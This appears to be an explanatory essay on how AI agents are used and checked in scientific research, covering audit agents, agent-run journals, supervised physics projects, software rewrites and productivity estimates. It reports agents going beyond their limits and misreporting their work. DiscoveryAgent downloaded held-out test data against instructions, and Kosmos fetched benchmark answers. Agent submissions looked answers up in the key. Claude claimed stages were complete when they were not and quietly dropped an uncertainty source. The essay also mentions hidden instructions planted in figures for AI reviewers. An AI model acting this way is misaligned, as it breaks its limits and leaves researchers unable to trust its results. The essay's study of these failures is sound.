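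*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every action in a structured set of checkpoints, along with the code, data and figures at that point. A separate audit agent can search these checkpoints, trace a claim to its source, rerun an analysis or answer a scientist's questions about it.

To test the audit agent, the researchers took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project on classifying stars. They altered 25 of them to make the results look better and asked the auditor to find the altered ones. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were really altered) and recall (the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged):

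F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 out of 1 with access to the trace, but 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have given a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.67. The auditor without the trace must therefore have missed most of the altered claims, which presumably looked reasonable in the report.

The organisation of the trace also mattered. Auditors did worse with the records of Kosmos and of an ordinary coding agent, even though both contained the necessary evidence. One altered claim gave the share of stars with a certain kind of measurement as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught it in the Kosmos records, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value. In the coding agent's records, all three auditors missed that the report had dropped a warning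 about using the same data to choose and evaluate a model. Queen and colleagues built one of the three systems in this comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

Every planted error contradicted the trace, so the auditor could find it by comparing the trace with the report. If an agent reads the sleep survey's 99s as hours, the trace and the report will agree, and both will be wrong. The score of 0.965 therefore measures how well the auditor finds misreporting, and it would probably be lower for mistakes in the research itself.

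Audit agents can also help human reviewers. Queen and colleagues planted errors in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations and gave eight people an hour to find them. All eight received the paper and the code, and four also received the checkpoints and an audit agent. The group with the audit agent reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error. The other group reported 21, one of which matched. The remaining reports weren't necessarily wrong, since the paper may also have contained errors that weren't planted. With four people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and part of it may come from the checkpoints rather than the agent.

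An audit agent also found that some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions relied on held-out test data, which DiscoveryAgent had downloaded against its instructions, and identified the round in which this happened. The team returned to the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and repeated the work from round 6. Later audits found no further access to the test data. Without checkpoints, the team would probably have had to discard the whole run. The team also excluded Kosmos from the same comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet.

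### Reading the paper or running the code

Some systems deliberately limit what their reviewers see. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), the final reviewers start a new conversation and receive only the manuscript, without the code, the raw data or the earlier discussion. This probably helps them read it as an outsider would, but they cannot check it against what the agents did.

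Mo summarises a 2025 audit in which Luo and colleagues examined two AI Scientist systems and found favourable choices of benchmark, test data that had leaked into training, misused metrics and results selected after the fact. Someone who read only the final paper could easily overlook these problems, and the auditors needed the logs and code to detect them. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer of papers cannot be trusted on its own. Authors can also manipulate such reviewers. In *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) reports that some published figures contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers.

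A study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for research preprints, provides the most extensive comparison of the two kinds of review. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the study in detail. For 12 weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. They wrote 936 studies, most of them experiments on small language models, and published the code and data with each. People chose the topics and provided the hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents used Claude models.

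The agents kept good records. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. When other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The agents also disclosed their failures, and only 22.6% of all studies reported that the data supported their main hypothesis.

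In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as editor and referees. It produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. The researchers tested the text-only referees on 16 drafts with a known flaw and on corrected versions of the same drafts. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected ones because the revisions disclosed the limitation. The agent editor said such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one", so their objections gave almost no indication of whether an author had dealt with the problem.

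The referees stopped working for a time when the journal ran out of credit, so the editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each:

- One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

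After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Criticism based only on a paper's text can still show what to check. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the published data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they called minor (20%). The referees' ratings were better than chance, but an author who acted only on the major criticisms would have missed the 24 minor ones that were fatal. An editor who rejected papers because of major criticisms would have been wrong about half the time.

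### Correct numbers, wrong conclusions

The agents' biggest problem was interpretation, and running the code did not solve it. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed. This mistake in reasoning can occur even when the numbers are accurate. Suppose a study estimates that a treatment lowers blood pressure by 2 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 5, so the result is not statistically significant. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with a reduction of nearly 5 points. To conclude that the treatment doesn't work, a researcher would need an interval narrow enough to rule out any reduction that matters.

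The agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plot showed a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself, but the collapse came from thousands of error messages returned by a service that had limited the number of requests. An audit that compared the plot with the saved output would have missed the error because the two matched.

A paper can also be correct and add little. In the first of two comparisons with human work that Maier reports, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 similar human preprints with authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored about 2 points higher for experimental rigour and for matching their claims to the evidence. Human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating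 results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The ratings are weak evidence of rigour because the models saw only the text, and all 21 configurations of text-only judges that the researchers tested elsewhere in the study failed a basic check with papers whose words had been scrambled.

The second comparison covered 125 agent studies and 166 human papers accepted at leading conferences, all on continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without forgetting old ones. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agent studies. The share that proposed a solution better than the strongest existing one was 76% for the human papers and 11% for the agent studies. Most agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves and did not propose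 a solution.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and nobody had selected the agents' studies. The first comparison used unselected preprints and found a much smaller difference. The agents' main weakness may be that they don't develop their findings. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

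### When a computer can check every step

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check a whole argument. It tests every step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. People can therefore know that a proof is valid without seeing the trace of the run or judging the model's reasoning. In November 2026, Torres reported on a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that AI had produced and a computer had formally verified.

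No such check exists for the sleep survey. A computer can confirm that the code gives −0.62 for all adults, but not that people reported their sleep accurately or that 99 means "refused". Someone has to establish those facts by other means.

People also have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the theorem they had in mind. Torres reports that the Lean version in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication did not match the theorem stated in the text. A proof can also be verified before anyone understands it. Nobody yet understands the verified proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians have started a joint project to extract a readable proof from it.

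## How researchers and agents divide the work

Researchers choose the question, decide what would count as an answer, check the agent's work and take responsibility for the result. They differ in how closely they watch the agent's intermediate steps, and they disagree about how closely they need to.

### A supervised workflow

In a supervised workflow, the researcher sets the agent's limits before it starts and inspects its work at planned points. *Agentic AI in Research*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, advises researchers to give an agent's loop a stopping criterion and a budget, add checkpoints to review intermediate output, and read the code behind any reported result. The table applies this advice to the sleep survey.

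| Point | What the researcher does | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks how blood pressure changes with each extra hour of sleep, among all adults | An answer to a different question, such as the effect in adults over 60 |
| Success criterion | Requires the code to recover a known slope from simulated data | Code that runs but calculates the wrong thing |
| Budget and stopping rule | Allows two hours and one main analysis, and asks for a list of any others | An agent that stops too early, never stops or searches for a significant result |
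| Review points | Reads the plan and a summary of the cleaned data before the agent fits a model | A wrong assumption that would affect every later step |
| Final check | Traces the main numbers to their source and reads the code | A report that doesn't match the work |

The success criterion should test the method without specifying the result, because asking the agent for a significant link would encourage p-hacking. Simulated data with a known slope can show whether the code works without favouring any result for the real survey.

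Researchers save the most work when they review early. Recoding the sleep survey's 99s takes one line of code before the agent fits a model, but after the agent has drafted a paper, the same fix also means redoing every estimate and figure.

How much of an agent's work researchers should review depends on the project. The Kempner Institute suggests reserving fuller autonomy for well-defined, low-stakes tasks and treating the results of fully autonomous research as leads to verify. This is practical advice rather than an experimental finding, but the cases below show what happens at each of these levels of autonomy.

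### Supervising Claude like a graduate student

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, tried close supervision in the last two weeks of December 2025. He recounts in *Vibe physics*, a guest post for Anthropic, that he chose the kind of project he would give a second-year graduate student. It involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris from a collision between an electron and a positron. The usual approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the project was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz was confident that he could do the calculation himself, so he could check every step.

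When Schwartz gave leading models the whole task in a single prompt, they all failed. He then had three models draft plans and merge them into a list of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude Opus 4.5 worked through the tasks and wrote a summary of each to a file. Schwartz gave it only written instructions and never edited a file.

Schwartz reviewed Claude's work and soon caught some simple mistakes. Claude said it was ready for the second stage when it had finished seven of the first stage's 14 tasks, and it later tried to merge two tasks into one. After three days it had a 20-page draft that looked professional. Schwartz then read it closely and, over the following days, found two serious problems.

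One error was in a plot for which Schwartz had requested a band showing three sources of uncertainty. Claude decided that one source was too large and left it out, then smoothed the curve. The other error was in the formula on which the rest of the paper depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz didn't spot the error right away. He needed hours to confirm it. After one short instruction, Claude derived the missing part and redid the calculations.

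Claude also needed an expert to tell it how to test its own results. Schwartz had to name the standard checks in his field, such as whether the new result agrees with a simpler calculation in cases where both should hold. Each check exposed errors and took Claude about five minutes, whereas a student who didn't know the method might have needed two weeks.

Schwartz also had two other companies' models, GPT and Gemini, check the calculations. If three checkers each missed 20% of errors independently, all three would miss the same error less than 1% of the time. But Schwartz found a few places where all three models had missed terms, so their mistakes probably overlap more than independent mistakes would.

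The finished paper contains a new theorem, and other physicists are using it. Schwartz wanted to name Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server doesn't allow this because a language model can't take responsibility. He credited Claude with the calculations and stated that he was fully responsible for the content. This is one expert's account of one project. The model is now a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

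By spring 2026 Schwartz was using language models in all his research and running four or five projects at once. He had gone back to writing the papers himself, because he enjoys it and it helps him think.

### Choosing problems that suit the model

Schwartz later stopped pushing Claude through problems he had picked and let it look for problems that suited its abilities (Schwartz, 2026, *Claude-shaped science*). One of these abilities is breadth of knowledge. For example, methods that particle physicists developed for difficult integrals also work on integrals that biologists use to compare possible evolutionary trees, but few people know both fields.

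*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) presents a toolkit built on this idea. It contains programs for exact calculations, including about a hundred for one family of physics integrals. Claude wrote many of the programs. A person sets the targets and standards, and Claude plans the calculation and runs the programs, which compute every number. If no existing program can do a step, Claude writes one, tests it on cases with known answers and adds it to the toolkit.

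When a tested program produces every number, Claude has less room to adjust a result to make it look right. Schwartz makes the stronger claim that no result rests on the model's judgment. That is true of the arithmetic, but Claude still chooses the method and writes many of the programs, so someone has to confirm that they calculate the right quantity.

Someone also has to decide whether the quantity is worth calculating. Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz brought in specialists from those fields to steer the work towards questions their colleagues cared about. He had used his expertise mainly to find errors in the first project, but in the second, experts contributed more by choosing the questions.

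### Rewriting scientific software

Much scientific software is old, slow or hard to install, because the small academic teams that write it have little time to maintain it. In July 2026, OpenAI published a field report on using agents to improve such software. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, collected eight case studies, mostly from biology. Four of them show how the test of success varied with the work:

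| Project | What the agent did | Test of success | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI.SIM, which simulates DNA sequencing | Made small edits for speed | Exactly the same output | 31% less running time |
| MHCflurry, which predicts what immune cells will detect | Replaced an ageing software library | The same predictions, within small tolerances | All predictions within tolerance |
| rustar-aligner, which matches RNA fragments to a genome | Rewrote more than 20,000 lines in another programming language | The same result for each fragment as the original program | 99.8% to 99.9% agreement on 10,000 yeast fragments |
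| bayesm, a statistics package | Rewrote parts of it, then added new methods | Statistical agreement, then tests on simulated data | Passed after corrections |

In seven of the eight projects, people spent most of their effort on testing. They chose representative data, set the acceptance criteria and worked out why two programs gave different results. The agents' own assessments were not reliable evidence that the work was complete. In the eighth project, HI.SIM, the agent built its own tests and needed almost no help after the first prompt. Its target was unusually clear because the output had to match the original exactly.

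Projects with less exact targets needed more human work. To get rustar-aligner beyond 90% agreement, the team had to follow individual fragments through both programs and find where the results diverged. The new methods in bayesm at first gave plausible but wrong results, and only additional diagnostic tests exposed the faults.

Tests can also be wrong. In the HelixForge project, a faulty check reported a problem that didn't exist, and the agent changed the main program in response. Someone therefore has to review the tests as well as the code, especially when an agent helped write both. Measured gains also depend on the test data. The agent's changes to hifiasm, a genome assembly program, cut its running time by 25% on simulated data but by 15% on real human data.

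These are selected examples, described afterwards by the people who did the projects, and Li and colleagues did not reproduce every result. OpenAI staff, who have a large stake in the technology, took part in at least three of the projects, including HI.SIM, the only hands-off success.

### Who maintains the code afterwards

An agent can finish a rewrite quickly, but users will report bugs and ask for changes for years. The teams in the field report arranged for this maintenance in different ways. The MHCflurry team released its changes within the original project. The original version of rustar-aligner no longer had an active maintainer, so the team gave the rewrite to scverse, a consortium that maintains biological software, to avoid relying on a single person.

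Another team rewrote FastQC, a program that checks the quality of sequencing data, and made it three times as fast. The team then transferred the improvements to the original program, which also became three times as fast, so users benefited without having to switch.

When programs are easy to rewrite, uncoordinated rewrites can make matters worse. If five groups each publish a faster version of the same program, users split among them and no version may get enough expert testing to be safe to use. Old programs also have undocumented behaviour that other software relies on and only their maintainers know about. Li and colleagues recommend contacting the maintainers well before a rewrite is ready, to agree on who will handle bug reports, credit and later changes.

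### Early verdicts on Claude Science

Outside accounts of Claude Science, Anthropic's application for scientists, describe a similar division of work. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie spoke to three users. Two, Stephen Francis and Jérôme Lecoq, had early access from Anthropic and appeared in its launch announcement, so they are not a neutral sample.

Francis uses it to suggest the next analysis. It often lists the three steps he already had in mind and a couple he hadn't thought of. Some lead nowhere, but his team finds that out faster. It also refused some of the team's requests about herpesviruses and brain tumours because of Anthropic's biosecurity rules, although Francis says the work has nothing to do with biosecurity.

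Lecoq values the record of where each fact in a literature review came from. But the reviews contained occasional mistakes, so his team had to check them carefully. The software also couldn't read papers behind a paywall, and it was weak at judging the quality of evidence. A human reviewer considers the quality of each study as well as the number that support a claim, and Lecoq could get the software to do this only to some extent.

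In *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), a launch-day account, a University of Virginia researcher describes using Claude Science for an analysis they had once lacked the time to do. A reviewer had wanted evidence for a sentence about species that move to a less threatened category on the Red List, the international inventory of species at risk, and the researcher had deleted the sentence instead. Claude Science proposed a plan, the researcher approved it, and the software then worked for about two hours without help, mostly waiting for data to download.

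The report included a sensible warning that apparent improvements among amphibians and mammals were probably due to reclassification. Even so, a quick look through the code showed choices the researcher would not have made, which the approved plan had evidently left open. The two hours produced a first draft of an analysis that had been waiting for more than a year, and the researcher intends to verify everything before publishing.

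### Who decides what

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's products. Scientists exploring research directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the question or idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

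智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, gives figures for all messages about ideas. Scientists brought a specific question to work on in about 35% of these messages, asked for improvements to an existing idea in 36%, and asked for research questions in 23%. The other 6% did not fit any of these groups.

Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. Researchers can also compare an answer with a paper, run the code or discard the result without sending another message, so the share of follow-ups doesn't measure how often they checked answers or how thoroughly.

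OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists, and about 45% said the time they spent checking and correcting answers limited the value of AI, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s coverage. In the same article, the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik warns that scientists who get their ideas from AI may converge on the same popular topics. Liao says it is still unknown how many of the AI's ideas end up in published papers.

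Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which covered all kinds of work and not only research. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, about what to do, and 20% of the execution decisions, about how to do it. Anthropic also compared users by their expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must follow counts as an expert, while a senior engineer who is new to a programming language counts as a beginner in it.

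An instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions by Claude, and one from an expert led to 12. Novices reached a verified success, with evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%.

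Expertise may not explain all of these differences. Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly might make its user look more expert. Anthropic reduced other distortions by comparing sessions with similar tasks and values. A verified success can also contain an error that neither the tests nor the user caught.

Companies studying their own products produced nearly all of these figures. The three people who wrote the ChatGPT study all work for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. Both companies used software to classify private conversations, so outsiders can't check the labels. The scientists in OpenAI's sample had also signed up for free access to its products, so they were probably more interested in AI than most. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, similarly combined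 data on the use of Google's Gemini with a survey of more than 600 scientists, who reported a substantial need to verify AI output. These companies have data nobody else has, but they benefit from showing that their products are useful and that users remain in control.

### What scientists need in order to trust an agent

Ai2, a nonprofit institute that develops AI models, took a different approach and interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026) groups their concerns into five dimensions of trust:

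- **Validation:** whether researchers can check that the result is right and that the agent followed the method they asked for.
- **Privacy:** whether the agent protects sensitive data and opens only the files it has permission to use.
- **Objectivity:** whether the work is free of bias, such as a literature search that finds only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.
- **Accountability:** who verifies the findings and stands behind them.
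- **Transparency:** whether researchers can see how the agent reached its answer.

A correct answer addresses only some of researchers' concerns about agents. If an agent estimates the effect of sleep correctly but uploads the participants' medical records to an outside service, the researcher still can't use it. The interviews covered seventeen people from a network that Ai2 had already surveyed, so they can't show how common each concern is. Ai2 also builds research agents itself. But interviews can reveal worries that a count of messages would miss. For example, one early-career biologist was deliberately limiting their use of AI to learn skills they could teach future students.

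### Whether steering and review are enough

Some researchers think people can leave the execution to agents. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026), who works at Anthropic, observes that most scientists still manage each step, and describes an alternative in which they specify a high-level objective and let a team of agents work on it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of OpenAI Codex users already run at least three agents at once at some point each week.

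There are good arguments for this view. Senior scientists already put their names to work by students and collaborators without repeating it themselves. Laboratories similarly validate an analyser against reference standards and then rely on it without rechecking it at every use. In Anthropic's figures, intermediate users did almost as well as experts, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit.

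Lotz and Wenzel agree that researchers' work is moving towards steering and review, but they see a limit to the comparison with instruments. An analyser always does the same job, while a research agent gets a different task each time, so good past results don't validate the next one. They also argue that only people who can check a result can take responsibility for it, and that someone who has never designed an analysis can't judge whether an agent is doing one correctly.

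In a November 2026 dispute about astrophysics, a widely shared post reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of them (*In defense of astrophysics*, 2026). In the first, Claude had objected to a claim that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and that Claude's correction relied too heavily on a calibration that the field generally avoids. Torrey checked only papers he knew, so this doesn't show how many of the 872 objections are mistaken. But a reader without his training would have had little reason to doubt the list.

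Even a competent reviewer may not look closely enough. Lotz and Wenzel cite the well-documented tendency of people to confirm an automated system's decisions instead of questioning them. Better agents could make this worse. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one report out of 50, its reviewer will mostly read sound reports and may be skimming by the time the bad one arrives.

Both sides want people to remain responsible. They disagree mainly about how much a reviewer has to know, which depends on the task. A reviewer can accept a result without following each step when the task has an exact target, as in HI.SIM. Schwartz had no such target for his formula, and he found the error because he had long experience of similar calculations. Most projects fall between these two cases, and even they need someone who knows the subject well enough to choose a good test.

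It is less clear where future reviewers will get that knowledge. Schwartz was glad to hand routine fitting and plotting to Claude, but he notes that graduate students learn largely by doing such work. Kelvin Lau, the third user in Mackenzie's article, fears that laboratory heads with little money will use agents instead of hiring new scientists. Loss of skill is plausible but has not yet been measured, because none of these studies followed researchers long enough to see whether their abilities declined.

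Lotz and Wenzel want training to preserve skills that everyday work no longer seems to require. For their own article, they had agents search the literature, summarise papers and look for counterarguments. The agents sometimes got an author's name wrong or gave a one-sided assessment. Lotz and Wenzel chose which works to cite, read them all and wrote the draft themselves.

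## What happens to the research process as a whole

Stephen Francis's group cut the time for a full analysis to about a tenth. That alone didn't make its research ten times as fast, because a project also includes choosing a question, gathering data, checking results and writing, and a faster analysis leaves most of that work unchanged. In a survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of scientists expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it completes research tasks faster. Whether they are right depends on how much of a project those tasks take up and what researchers do with the time they save.

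### The bottleneck formula

Suppose one task takes up a share f of a project's working time, and an agent makes that task s times as fast. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here 1 − f is the time for everything else, which stays the same, and f/s is the new time for the task. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

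Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates that data analysis takes up 27.6% of the time researchers spend on research tasks. If an agent makes only the analysis ten times as fast, a project would take 0.724 + 0.0276 = 0.752 of its original time, or 376 hours instead of 500, which makes it 1.33 times as fast overall.

Someone also has to check the agent's work. If checking takes a quarter of the original analysis time, it adds 0.25 × 0.276 = 0.069 to the total, and the project runs only 1.22 times faster.

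| Speed of the analysis | Whole project, no checking | Whole project, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| 10 times faster | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| 100 times faster | 1.38 | 1.26 |

Once the agent is fast, making it faster helps very little. With checking included, going from 10 to 100 times faster raises the gain from 1.22 to 1.26. Halving the checking time while the agent stays 10 times faster raises it to 1.27, so making the work easier to check can help more than making the agent much faster. The gain disappears if checking takes 90% of the time the analysis used to take, which can happen when the agent has written a lot of code.

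Software can do some of the checking. Francis told The Scientist that early users of Claude Science asked for a "replication" button, which makes the software review its own output sceptically, and that the button noticeably improved accuracy. This saves researchers time only if they can safely do less checking themselves.

The 27.6% is an average, and f differs between projects. If analysis takes 60% of the work, as it might in a study of existing data, making it ten times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 2.2. The figure also leaves out teaching, reviewing and other duties, which take up 63.4% of researchers' time according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Data analysis is therefore about 10% of the job, or about four hours in a 40-hour week. An agent that works ten times as fast would save 3.6 of those hours, minus any time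 spent checking its work.

### Changes the formula doesn't cover

The formula assumes that a project keeps the same steps in the same order. A researcher with a fast agent may rearrange them. In the sleep survey, for example, the researcher could have an agent summarise the first 200 interviews, where about 20 refusals would show up as 99 hours of sleep. The survey firm could then reword the question before it interviews the other 3,800 people. This hardly changes the hours worked, but it produces better data.

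The formula also counts hours of work, which can differ greatly from the time until a project is finished. Suppose a 500-hour project takes a year because the team has to wait for ethics approval and for data. Making the analysis ten times faster saves 124 hours, or about three working weeks. If the waiting times stay the same, the project takes 49 weeks instead of 52, so it is only 1.06 times as fast. But the researcher has 124 hours for another project.

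Working on projects in parallel can therefore increase a researcher's output even when no single project finishes much sooner. The physicist Matthew Schwartz works this way. But if checking takes a quarter of the original analysis time, each 500-hour project needs about 35 hours of checking, and five projects need more than four working weeks.

Some analyses, such as the Red List analysis that Claude Science drafted, would never have happened without an agent. The researcher had given up on that one, so a speed-up factor can't describe the change. Agents also make it practical to rerun a published study with every defensible specification, which now costs tens of dollars. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that this kind of change matters more than speed. In cosmology, for example, researchers could compare whole families of theories of gravity with the data instead of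 a few favourites. The argument is plausible, but it is based on what AI could do rather than on measurements of what it has done.

Researchers can also use the saved time to run more analyses. If each analysis becomes ten times as fast and they run ten times as many, the project takes as long as before. The extra analyses may show how robust the result is, or they may only give the researchers more chances to find a statistically significant one.

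### Which research tasks go to Claude

Anthropic's November study shows which parts of research people now use its products for. It covers 207,049 research sessions from August 2 to September 30, 2026, with 128,914 in Claude's general interfaces and 78,135 in Claude Code. A language model assigned each transcript a field and a task from *SciNet* (Althoff, 2026), a dataset that divides research into 7,262 tasks and includes estimates of how long researchers spend on each. According to PyTorchKR, the team kept only these labels and never saw the scientists' data or ideas.

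| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, who ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for their results and data gathering as the second most important. Both account for a smaller share of sessions than their importance would suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports several explanations from Anthropic. Gathering data often involves physical work, and some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas or think current AI is poor at it. People may also discuss ideas in sessions that the classifier labelled as something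 else.

In Claude Science, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions, about the same as their share of research time. People also gave it larger jobs. A typical session did work that would have taken a person an estimated 10.3 hours, more than twice as much as in the general interface, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news article. The low share of idea generation in Claude Code may therefore reflect the product and the people who choose it more than what AI can do.

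Anthropic had language models compare pairs of research tasks and judge which task in each pair AI could do better. The top fifth of the ranking includes plotting data and running statistical tests. In Claude, these top-ranked tasks' share of use was about twice their share of research time, and in Claude Code it was about four times. People rarely used either product for the bottom fifth, which includes purifying mixtures in a laboratory. Scientists therefore seem to use AI mostly for tasks it does well, which aren't necessarily the ones that delay their projects.

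These figures have several weaknesses:

- A session can last a minute or a day, so a share of sessions isn't a share of work.
- The sample includes only personal plans, so it leaves out scientists who use Claude through an employer's account.
- Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions, so the mix of tasks partly reflects their field.
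- The classifier identified the right task in only 69% of 5,000 artificial test transcripts. It did better on broader labels, with 83% accuracy for the field.
- Althoff built SciNet with a language model, so the 27.6% isn't a measurement from time diaries.

The large differences in the table would probably remain if these errors were corrected. Keeping only the sessions classified with high confidence changed the study's main correlations by no more than 0.04.

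### How Anthropic gets from 2 to 16

Anthropic also used an economic model to estimate how much more research scientists could produce on the same budget. The model has three scenarios. In the first, every field makes full use of AI's current abilities. In the second, AI does 75% of non-physical work, and in the third it does all of it.

| Field | Current abilities | 75% of non-physical work | All non-physical work |
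|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | About 7 | 15 to 16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | About 8 | 15 to 16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |

For the first scenario, Anthropic used its survey and its ranking of tasks to estimate how much of each task AI can take over. The total was 27% to 52% of working hours, depending on the field. In the model, a researcher costs $95 an hour and an agent $30, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to do what takes a person one hour. Each hour of human work that AI takes over therefore costs $6 instead of $95.

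This price ratio explains most of the numbers. If s in the bottleneck formula is 95/6 = 15.8 and f is the share of hours that AI takes over, the gain is 1.34 when f is 27% and 1.95 when f is 52%. Anthropic's estimates for current abilities range from 1.35, for the arts, to 2.02. If AI takes over all the hours, the formula gives 15.8. The figure of 16 therefore follows from the assumed prices, and it would be about 32 if AI cost half as much.

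The formula gives much lower results than Anthropic's model for the cases in between. With 75% of the work taken over, it gives 3.4, while Anthropic's model gives 8 for computer science. For a laboratory science where 40% of the work is physical, it gives 2.3 instead of 3 to 4. Anthropic's model probably allows extra work on the automated steps to make up for a shortage of the others, for example when researchers run many more analyses on the data from each experiment. That is reasonable up to a point, but where more analysis can't replace another experiment, the gains will be closer to the lower figures.

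The third scenario also depends on people not having to check anything. If they still spent a quarter of the original time on checking, the gain would fall from about 16 to about 3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the simulations don't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or for the quality of the hypotheses. Anthropic presents the results as scenarios, not forecasts.

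About 40% of the surveyed scientists expected AI to carry out entire research projects independently by 2030, and 64% by 2035, while 16% thought it never would. Most respondents already used AI actively and worked in the life and health sciences, so scientists in general may expect less automation.

### A research organisation that already uses agents heavily

AI companies are a useful test because their research is mostly done on computers. According to 新智元, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as before and attributed about 80% of the increase to Claude. An Anthropic researcher quoted in the article said that the remaining bottlenecks were ideas and computing power, and that code had stopped being one some time ago.

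A gain of 1.9 is close to the gain for computer science at current abilities in Anthropic's scenario, but the two measure different things and the match may be a coincidence. The estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it could help competitors. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

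### Seven hours a week

In a September 2026 Google study, Codreanu and colleagues asked scientists how much time AI saves them. Respondents reported saving an average of just under seven hours a week and said they put most of that time back into research. If a 40-hour week's work now takes 33 hours, the whole job goes about 1.2 times as fast.

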